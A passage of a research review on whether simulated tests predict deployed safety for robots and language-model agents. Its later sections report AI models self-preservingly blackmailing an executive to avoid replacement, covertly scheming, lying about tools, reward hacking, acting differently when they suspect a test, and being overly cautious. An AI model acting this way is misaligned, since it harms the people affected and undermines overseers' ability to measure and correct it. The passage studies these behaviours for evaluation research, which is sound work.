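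This is encouraging evidence that trained safe behaviour can carry over to new tasks and persist through further training. But the test tasks used the same kind of invented replies as the training tasks. No real files were at risk, so nobody could discover from a run that, for example, a folder named "old" held the only copy of someone's thesis. The scoring model used a list of risks that people had written for each task, and could easily miss a risk that wasn't listed.

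The safer models were also less helpful, although some strategies would have scored well on both safety and helpfulness. An agent could, for example, inspect the disk and then offer the user a choice of files to delete. None of the training methods reliably produced such a strategy. The same problem arises with robots that stay within a safety budget by hardly moving.

ToolEmu's warnings are only partly reliable. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers judged 68.8 percent of the failures it flagged to be real risks. The rest were false alarms, which could make an agent trained on them too cautious. The reviewers checked only flagged failures, so their results don't show how many dangers ToolEmu missed.

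Safety can also carry over between different sets of tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using 55 file-system tasks, then tested them without further adjustment on eight other kinds of tool, including GitLab, Notion and online shops. Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded in 41 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the underlying model. A defence called MAGE reduced this to 16 to 34 percent, and the paper's own method did better still in nearly every comparison. This is a demanding test of how well the defences work with unfamiliar tools, but it doesn't compare an agent's behaviour on simulated and live versions of the same service.

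For robots, As and colleagues measured the same safety cost in simulation and on hardware. An equivalent study of language-model agents would train them not to do something unsafe, such as deleting files without permission, then count how often they did it with simulated tools and in real accounts with real users. Developers may have such figures from their own products, but published ones are hard to find.

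### Which lessons from robotics apply

Training in varied environments helps software agents too. Zhou and colleagues replaced the clean examples in an agent's training with versions that contained typing errors, confusing tool names or misleading descriptions, much as roboticists vary friction and mass. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this closed about 27 percent of the accuracy gap caused by misleading information about tools, and about 27 percent of the gap caused by run-time errors, which the training had not included.

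Variety also matters for safety, since more varied safety training was one of the three remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues. A developer who wants an agent to ask before deleting anything should train that behaviour across many tools and kinds of request, including long tasks where deletion is a minor step.

But developers can't randomise software the way engineers randomise a robot's physics, because software has no short list of uncertain numbers to vary. One company's "delete" button moves a file to a recoverable bin and another's erases it permanently, and no value lies halfway between the two. Refund policies and access rights are also human decisions that can change suddenly. Zhou and colleagues based their 22 types of disturbance on documented failures, which makes them realistic but leaves out failures that nobody has reported.

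This also weakens the guarantee of a robust CMDP, which holds only if the real environment is in the chosen set of environments. For office software, nobody knows how to define a set that is sure to include next year's tools and users without also including so many disasters that the safest agent would do nothing.

Engineers can copy software exactly, which they can't do with a floor or a tyre. A test environment can run the same database program as the live service, with the same permissions and error messages. The remaining differences come mainly from data, outside services and people. For actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, running a copy of the software is worth the extra effort compared with inventing its replies.

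Checking the environment is at least as important here as in robotics. In the artificial websites, missing steps that made a task impossible were less common than wrong or placeholder content, but did more damage to learning. For safety, engineers also need to check whether an agent can get full marks by breaking a rule, which the website study did not do. An engineer could test this by trying to cheat in each environment before training begins, and could add penalties for side effects such as a duplicate payment.

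The most serious flaw in the analogy is that training can change a language model's behaviour more broadly than a robot's. A walking robot that learns to exploit a simulator's floor will slip on a real one, but it won't start sabotaging its engineers' work. A language model already has a broad range of behaviour from its earlier training, and MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that rewarding one kind of cheating can change how it acts in unrelated situations. A more realistic coding environment would not have prevented this. Developers therefore have to test a newly trained agent well beyond the tasks it practised.

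Developers can use real outcomes to correct some of the remaining errors. A shop could record which refunds its staff later reversed, and a storage service could record which deleted files its users asked to restore. Developers could turn some of these cases into training tasks that include the consequence the simulation missed, and keep others for testing. Methods that reweight old recordings, such as Dejavu, will be harder to apply. They require the current agent to sometimes take the same actions as the new one, which is less likely when agents write their own commands and have an enormous number of possible actions.

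## How well do simulated tests predict failures after release?

Studies that compare a finished system's results in simulation with its behavior after release suggest that simulated tests are often good at picking the better of two systems. The tests are less reliable at predicting how often either system will fail. Most studies of robots compare task success without counting safety failures.

### Ranking, forecasting and finding

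A simulated test can rank systems by showing that one controller collides less often than another. It can also forecast a failure rate, such as 20 collisions in 1,000 trips, or find a situation in which the system does something dangerous.

Simulated tests can rank systems correctly by safety and still greatly underestimate how often they fail. Suppose three delivery robots collide in 2, 4 and 8 percent of real trips but in only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 percent of simulated ones. The simulated ranking is correct, and the Pearson correlation between simulated and real rates is 1, because each real rate is ten times the simulated one. But a company that buys the safest robot and relies on its simulated rate will expect 2 collisions per 1,000 trips, when the real rate is 20 per 1,000.

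Finding a failure in a test doesn't show how often it will happen after release either. If engineers roll a ball in front of the best robot 100 times and it hits the ball 30 times, they have found a real weakness. But the robot won't collide in 30 percent of its trips, because balls rarely roll in front of it. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly warns that the success rate of deliberate attacks is not the rate at which harm occurs naturally.

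Correlation is also an imperfect measure of ranking. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates. Many robot studies therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Each policy is given the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or 0 if there is none. The MMRV is the average of these values. If three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 55 percent of real trials and the simulator reverses the last two, the values are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, and the MMRV is about 0.03. An MMRV of 0 means that the simulator ranks every pair correctly, but its success rates may still be far from the real ones.

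### Robot tests inside generated video

A video world model can take an image of a scene and a robot's planned movements and generate a video of what would happen. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used one to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. On ordinary tasks, the video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real trials showed. It also predicted which changes to a scene would most reduce the best version's performance. Unfamiliar objects reduced it the most and extra clutter the least.

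*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies in 4,186 episodes generated by a video model. The policies' scores in these episodes had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on a real-robot leaderboard, and the correlation improved with more trials. A vision-language model scored each episode from 0 to 5. It gave credit for progress made before the video model made a mistake, such as making an object vanish, so that the policy wasn't blamed for the mistake.

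*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.983, for six policies in 540 evaluations. That test was easier in one respect, because the world model received each policy's sequence of actions and the policy didn't have to react to generated images.

Simulated tests often rank policies correctly but get their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), simulations reconstructed from real scenes ranked three types of policy perfectly on two tasks, but usually underestimated their success rates by 7 to 14 percentage points. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing video models overestimated success, sometimes showing a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. The overestimate was largest for the weakest policies: a line fitted to the models' results predicts a success rate of about 18 percent for a policy whose true rate is 10 percent, and about 91 percent for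 one whose true rate is 90 percent. The "true" rates in this study came from a physics simulator.

An average over many tasks can also hide one task that the simulation predicts very badly. *X2Real* (2026) copied a real test booth in simulation and found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for general handling tasks, which fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. The policy placed glasses on a wooden shelf in 70 percent of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. On another task, it nearly always succeeded in both settings but moved differently. The success rate doesn't reflect that difference, which could affect whether the arm hits something.

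*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that the agreement between simulated and real results depends on which policies researchers test. A simulator that ranks familiar policies well may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits an error in the model. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an extreme example. Policies trained in learned simulators fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes of a physics test. The simulators had been accurate on held-out recordings, but the 10,000 rows of recorded data they were learned from contained no falls.

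### Counting safety violations separately

In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured safety separately from success on 200 simulated household tasks. A program checked every step for violations such as spills, collisions or actions done in a forbidden order. Between 6 and 21 percent of successful runs included a violation.

Peng and colleagues also tested policies on a real Franka arm, in scenes that roughly matched the simulated ones. The safety failures persisted, but the simulated and real results agreed only partly. The team suggests that simulation can be a useful but imperfect indicator of real safety problems.

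Violation rates also need to account for robots that do nothing. Before training on safe demonstrations, one policy touched a task object in 41 percent of simulated runs and broke a rule in 54 percent of those, or about 22 percent of all runs. After training, it touched an object in 84 percent of runs and broke a rule in 21 percent of those, or about 18 percent of all runs. The overall rate fell by only about 4 percentage points, although the policy broke rules much less often when it acted.

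Safety can transfer from simulation to reality better than task performance when the two depend on different sensors. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a mobile robot's success rate fell from 77.1 percent in simulation to 61.1 percent in 18 real runs, partly because its position tracker drifted. Its safety filter used only a laser scanner, and the robot had no collisions. With the filter switched off, the robot succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8 percent of runs. Having no collisions in 18 runs is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15 percent.

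Video models have so far been most useful for safety in finding failures. The Google DeepMind team used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of real scenes, then ran a robot policy in videos generated from them. In the videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. The team then set up both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

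These examples show that a video test can reveal a danger before a real robot causes harm, but not how many of the test's warnings were false or how many dangers it missed. In the eight-second videos, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere during contact, so a person still had to judge whether an error came from the robot or the video model.

### Driving tests

A driving simulator can also produce false alarms. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system three times each on a real road, in an ordinary simulator, and in a simulator with images reconstructed from camera recordings. The system completed every run on the road and in the reconstructed simulator. In the ordinary simulator, it failed every time, after about a fifth of the route. The more realistic images removed the false alarms, but because the system never failed on the road, the experiment couldn't test whether those images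 would reveal a real failure.

Some measurements carry over from simulation to reality better than others. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to drive forwards. The shape of the manoeuvre matched, but the real car peaked at 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation. On a curve of the same radius, a car going 2.3 times as fast also turns 2.3 times as fast, so measures of how fast the car turned matched only after a correction for speed. A safety limit on turning speed would therefore give very different results in the two tests.

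Engineers can use a small set of matched real drives to correct a larger simulated test. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this with a statistical technique called a control variate:

estimate = R + β(S_all − S_matched).

R is the average real result, S_matched is the average when the same drives run in simulation, S_all is the average over many more simulated drives, and β is a weight. Suppose a car strays an average of 30 centimetres from the lane centre on its real drives, but 20 when those drives run in simulation. If the average over 10,000 simulated drives is 24 centimetres and β is 1, the estimate is 30 + (24 − 20) = 34 centimetres, and the simulator's 10-centimetre error cancels out.

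With plenty of simulated drives, this technique reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between matched real and simulated results. At ρ = 0.9, this has the same effect as running about five times as many real drives. *Sim2Val* found high correlations on real roads for lane position and distance to other road users. But the technique cannot correct a simulated crash rate if none of the matched real drives includes a crash.

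*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* adds that the reference a simulation is compared with may itself be partly simulated. It therefore compares scenes, sensors and controls separately, and doesn't assume that a reference with more physical parts gives stronger evidence.

### When a simulated pass fails on a real device

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a command that passes in simulation fails on a real device. They ran the same scenarios in a smart-home simulator and on real lights in a home. They used a camera to detect whether the real lights were on or off, after checking that it could reliably tell the difference. If the camera failed this check or a recording was missing, they counted the trial as undecided instead of as agreement.

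The simulator passed all 240 trials in the main test. On the real lights, the number of false passes depended on what the test checked and when:

| Check | False passes |
|---|---|
| The software reported the command as completed | 240 of 240 |
| The software reported the right state | 20 of 240 |
| The camera saw the right state | 42 of 240 |
| The light settled into the right state | 0 of 240 |

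All 42 failures in the camera recordings occurred when a light was checked within a quarter of a second of a command to switch it off. The light was still on but went out soon afterwards, whereas the simulator had treated switching off as instantaneous. When an AI agent planned the actions, the camera recordings showed 12 false passes in 32 trials, and again every light eventually reached the correct state.

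A light that goes out a fraction of a second late is harmless, and an agent could avoid the problem by waiting before it checks. Longer delays are more serious. After someone switched on a television by other means, the software kept reporting its old state, for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest cases. An agent that relied on a similarly outdated report from a space heater's smart plug could wrongly conclude that the heater was off.

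Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict false passes. From earlier trials, they calculated a risk for each combination of check, type of action and device set-up as

(k + ½)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of passes and k is how many of them failed on real devices. For 42 failures in 240 passes, this gives 17.6 percent. They fixed these risks and applied them to a new set-up, in which a door sensor switched a lamp. The passes here came from real home software connected to virtual devices, so the test covered only the last step to physical hardware.

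They scored each forecast by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Trusting every pass gave a score of 0.19 in the first group of sessions and 0.32 in the second, while their own forecast scored 0.11 and 0.09. In all eleven sessions, their forecast also beat one that did not account for which property the test checked.

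The evidence for prediction comes from only one home and 132 trials, and six of the eight sessions in the second group had identical outcomes. A simple table of each device's past delays did better in seven of those eight sessions, when the researchers controlled the lighting with curtains. At an office and a second home with different equipment, the software's reports produced no false passes because the software changed a light's reported state only after the device confirmed the change. The rates are therefore specific to one installation, and a developer would need to measure them again elsewhere.

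A second simulator didn't help. It gave the same result as the first on every trial that both could run, and 21 of its 120 passes failed the camera check. Two simulators that leave out the same delay will both miss the failures caused by that delay.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Language-model developers have an advantage over robot engineers because they can reuse real situations. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described "production evaluations", which use real user traffic to anticipate misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work with a method called Deployment Simulation, and slightly refines the earlier categories of misaligned behaviour.

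The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, without information that identifies the users, and cut each one off after a certain user message. The candidate model, which is not yet public, writes the next response. Another model checks the response for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. The share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real responses and compare the rates.

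The main study covered 20 categories of failure, from hateful content to lying about tools, and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. It excluded business accounts, programming tools, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to ordinary chat. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real traffic and much lower than the rate for conventional tests.

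Williams and colleagues first tested whether Deployment Simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. As a baseline, they used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent).

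These 13 cases cover disallowed content across three releases, and the forecasts for the first two releases were made in hindsight. Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremist content, where it predicted no change because no model had failed any of the prompts. Deployment Simulation's lead over the baseline is smaller if those three cases are excluded (9 correct forecasts to 7, out of 10) or if smaller changes are included (20 to 16, out of 27).

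### How far off the forecast rates were

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but before looking at the real results. They later corrected two errors in the baselines, both of which had favoured their own method.

The table shows some of the results, in incidents per 100,000 responses:

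| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its rate for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast implied that this behaviour would fall to a sixth of GPT-5.2's actual rate, but it became three times as common.

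OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15. This is accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but occasional errors ten times that size make any single forecast hard to trust.

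The method also failed one of its main tests. Williams and colleagues had predicted that it would beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the method was closer in 8 of those. OpenAI argues that the categories with these larger changes matter most, but a developer can't know before release which ones they will be, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on them.

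To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its rates in production had to come from the simulated environment. That environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst estimate for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service, and has since fixed the problem.

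Some uncertainty would remain even then. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI adjusts its instructions to the model after release. The same grading model also labelled the forecast and real responses. If it misses half of all lies before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both half what they should be.

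### Tools that depend on the outside world

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and those files may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to write the tools' replies, as ToolEmu does. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to online services. If the agent runs a command that needs only the code, the simulator can run it in the copy and return the real output.

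The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. With all of the extra information, this rose to 49.5 percent, almost exactly the 50 percent expected from guessing.

A simulated reply can look real and still be wrong. A simulated server might report a backup that doesn't exist, and an agent that then deletes the original would seem to have done no harm. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself is a better test, and it produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. The sample included only sessions for which the researchers had the complete state of the code, so sessions that depend on less well-recorded systems could be harder to reproduce.

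### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried using a public collection, WildChat. It contains a million conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024, in exchange for free access. The researchers had five newer OpenAI models write the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations.

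Forecasts made with WildChat were rougher than those made with recent private data, but still informative. In the main study, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. Tests with WildChat showed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate, although the models in the original conversations did not behave this way.

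WildChat predicted behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work, much less accurately. Errors in those six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so a model had few chances to mishandle a long task.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For 11 models, the ranking put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order as Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. They suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults such as made-up facts. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is little evidence about dangerous behaviour, and both tests could rank models well but still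 miss the failures that matter most.

### Simulated customers are too easy

Many tests of customer-service agents use a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 recruited participants, who played customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. Both groups dealt with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2.

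The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4 percent with people but as low as 22.2 percent in simulation, an underestimate of about two fifths. Most general-purpose models used to simulate customers overstated the agent's success rate. Models trained specially to imitate users understated it, which the researchers attribute mainly to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

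Simulated customers tend to give all the relevant details at once and stay polite when the agent makes a mistake. A simulated customer might begin with a full name, email address and order number, while a person would ask for help with a return and wait for questions. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's. The agent therefore gets little practice at asking for missing information or dealing with someone who is annoyed.

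Simulated customers were also poor judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on how human it sounded and on willingness to use it again. τ-bench's automatic score, which compares the final database with an expected result, often differed from people's judgments. People judged the task a success in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and said the agent failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those it marked as successes.

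The simulated customers were hard to make more realistic. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to act more like a person, some features improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons and checking the conclusions with real people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

The participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role, with no money of their own at stake. The study also measured task success and satisfaction, not harm. A real customer about to lose a large refund may push much harder for an exception to the rules, and a test with a polite simulated customer would not show whether the agent gives in to that pressure.

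### Rare harms and new uses

A replay of ordinary traffic can reveal only what happens in the sampled conversations. If a model causes a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10 percent chance of including one. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten catastrophes daily. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

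The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They calculate that this rules out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 responses, provided the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is thin, because calculator hacking is the only new misbehaviour the audit has been shown to catch, and it was fairly common.

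Developers can find rarer failures by sampling more heavily from risky conversations, as Williams and colleagues propose. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about dangerous chemicals, and the model gives lethal advice in one of every 10,000 of those. The overall rate is 1 in 10 million. A million replays of ordinary traffic would probably contain no such failure, but a million replays of conversations about dangerous chemicals would contain about 100. Dividing the failure rate in those conversations by 1,000 gives the overall rate. This works only if the developer already knows which conversations are risky and has enough of them.

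Hand-built tests can create the dangerous situation directly, even if it has never come up. A tester can ask for help with a weapon in a hundred different ways, or leave a password where an agent will find it. The result shows how often the model fails once it is in that situation. To forecast the harm, a developer also needs to know how often the situation will arise:

rate of harm = how often the situation arises × how often the model fails in it.

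Developers can use replayed traffic to estimate how often common situations arise, but they may have to guess for rare ones. A severe enough failure is worth fixing however often it occurs. OpenAI therefore describes Deployment Simulation as a complement to adversarial tests rather than a replacement.

Past traffic also reflects what people could do with the previous model. Users stop asking for things that never work and start again when a new model can do them. Attackers also adapt their requests once they can try the new model. The replay covers only one response at a time, so it doesn't show how a user would react or where the conversation would go. And if a developer gives a model access to customers' bank accounts for the first time, no earlier conversation shows what the model does with that access, so someone has to write those tests by hand.

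## What can a simulated test show when the agent suspects it is a test?

A developer can copy a live service exactly and still get a misleading test result, because the agent may be able to tell it is working in a copy. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it.

### Why accurate dynamics don't help

Evaluation awareness is a different problem from simulator inaccuracy, because an agent can recognize a test from its inputs even when the simulator gets the consequences of its actions right. Suppose every test customer has an email address ending in "example.com". However accurately the test simulates payments, it shows what the agent does when it sees such addresses, which real customers never have.

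Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 percent of the episodes it believes are real and in none of those it suspects are tests. It suspects a test in 80 percent of test episodes and in 10 percent of real ones. In testing, it can misbehave only in the remaining 20 percent of episodes, so the developer measures a rate of 0.2 × 5 = 1 percent. In deployment, it can misbehave in 90 percent of episodes, so the rate is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 percent. Running another million test episodes would make the 1 percent estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 4.5 percent.

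If the test situations otherwise resemble the real ones, the gap is

real rate − test rate = (s_test − s_real) × (m_real − m_test).

Here s_test and s_real are the shares of test and real episodes in which the agent suspects a test, and m_real and m_test are the rates at which it misbehaves when it believes an episode is real or a test, respectively. In the example, the gap is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 percentage points. The gap disappears if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings or behaves the same whatever it believes.

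The simulation lemma doesn't guarantee safety here. A perfect copy has no transition error, so ε_T is 0. But if the agent forms its suspicion from the first input, the difference between the starting distributions, ε₀, is at least 0.7. If the agent can always tell tests from real episodes, ε₀ is 1, and the lemma's bound on the real cost is no lower than the maximum possible cost.

Evaluation awareness can also cause a test to rank the more dangerous of two agents as the safer one. Suppose a second agent never suspects a test and misbehaves in 2 percent of all episodes. It would look twice as dangerous as the first agent in the test, although it misbehaves less than half as often in deployment.

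Safety training can seem to work when it has only made the agent more likely to suspect a test. If the first agent came to suspect 96 percent of test episodes and nothing else changed, its measured rate would fall from 1 to 0.2 percent, but its rate in deployment would still be 4.5 percent.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model later that day. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the replacement. In the main version, which also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs.

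The researchers then added a notice that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and told it to consider which before acting. In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 stated that the situation was real 21.4 percent of the time and that it was an evaluation 64.8 percent of the time, and reached no conclusion in the rest. It chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs it called real and 6.5 percent of those it called an evaluation.

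This would be expected if believing in a test prevented blackmail, but it is only a correlation. The researchers didn't assign the model's belief in each run. The model wrote its belief and its plan in the same passage of reasoning, so something else could have shaped both. For instance, when the model reasoned unusually carefully, it might have noticed the story's contrived details and also rejected blackmail on moral grounds. Or when it was already heading towards blackmail, it might have called the scenario real because a threat makes no sense in a fictional one. In either case, convincing the model that the scenario was real might not change how often it chose blackmail.

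Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its actions. The notice itself may have affected the results too. Blackmail rates came close to the usual high level only in runs where the model said the scenario was real. To the researchers, this suggests that models may assume a scenario is real when nobody raises the question.

### Editing a model's reasoning

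To show that a belief affects behaviour, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this in September 2025 as part of a study on scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about it before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains that they then counted covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task. The tests used more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training environments. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports how often the models' reasoning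 mentioned being tested:

| Model | Covert actions, before → after | Mentions of a test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Covert actions nearly disappeared, but the models also became more likely to mention a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo describes how the team checked whether this awareness affected behaviour. They removed passages that mentioned a test from o3's reasoning and let the model continue, and covert actions became more common. Covert actions became less common when they inserted such passages from other runs into reasoning that had none. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the blackmail result.

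In some runs, the edits didn't change the model's behaviour. Hobbhahn suggests that removing the visible sentences may leave some awareness of being tested inside the model, and that the model may have several conflicting goals.

The models' stated suspicion of being tested can't explain the whole improvement. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5 percent of runs. Even if all those runs would otherwise have included a covert action, o3's covert action rate would have been only about 4.9 percent, well below the 13 percent before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8 percent, compared with 8.7 percent before training. The rest of the improvement could come from greater honesty, unstated suspicion, or both.

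On a set of conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. If realistic conversations make the model less likely to suspect a test, we would expect a smaller improvement. But OpenAI measured deception differently in these conversations and does not know why the improvement was smaller.

Training meant only to improve a model's abilities, not its safety, raised its awareness of being tested even more. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from one such experimental run and found that mentions of a test rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent.

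### Suppressing the idea of a test

Editing written reasoning can't remove a suspicion that the model never writes down. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to weaken such suspicions inside the model.

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers recorded the activations for the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted one list from the other. The difference is a direction associated with fiction. Pushing the activations the opposite way while the model runs should make it treat its situation as less fictional. The researchers tried 14 such directions, including some from a tool that splits activations into labelled features, such as "Fake or suspicious content".

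They used three sets of scenarios in which the model had a chance to do something wrong:

| Scenarios | Unaltered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations such as deleting evidence | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a check, the researchers also suppressed ten randomly chosen features equally strongly in the first set of scenarios. Mentions of a test fell by less, and the model took no misaligned actions. Disturbing the model therefore does not by itself explain the increase in misaligned actions.

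Awareness of being tested made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look safer, but it didn't account for all of the model's good behaviour. Even with that awareness suppressed, the model took misaligned actions less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11 percent of the first set of scenarios and over 40 percent of the research ones. An earlier training version was more sensitive to the suppression and sometimes did worse than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the model also improved later in training in ways that don't depend on awareness.

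In one of the first scenarios, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. With one direction suppressed, it deleted them, so an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may have contributed to the original refusal. But the altered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, so the suppression may simply have damaged its reasoning.

The directions might carry information about ethics as well as about tests, which Anthropic considers unlikely but can't rule out. The 8–9 percent rate is the highest from many directions, each tested on 100 prompts, so it is probably somewhat too high by chance (the winner's curse). Most directions produced rates between 0 and 5 percent.

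### When the question isn't "test or real?"

In similar experiments on o3, pushing the model's activations towards "evaluation" or "deployment" sometimes improved its behaviour and sometimes made it worse. On some tests, pushing in either direction removed the misaligned actions. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, takes this as a sign that the difference between tests and deployment is the wrong concept, at least for this model.

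The post studies a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about rewards, grading or monitoring that lie outside the task's scenario. In one example, a model told not to write code for its calculations considers doing so anyway, then decides against it because someone might see that it had run the code. A model can reason this way without believing it is in a test, and could do the same in ordinary use.

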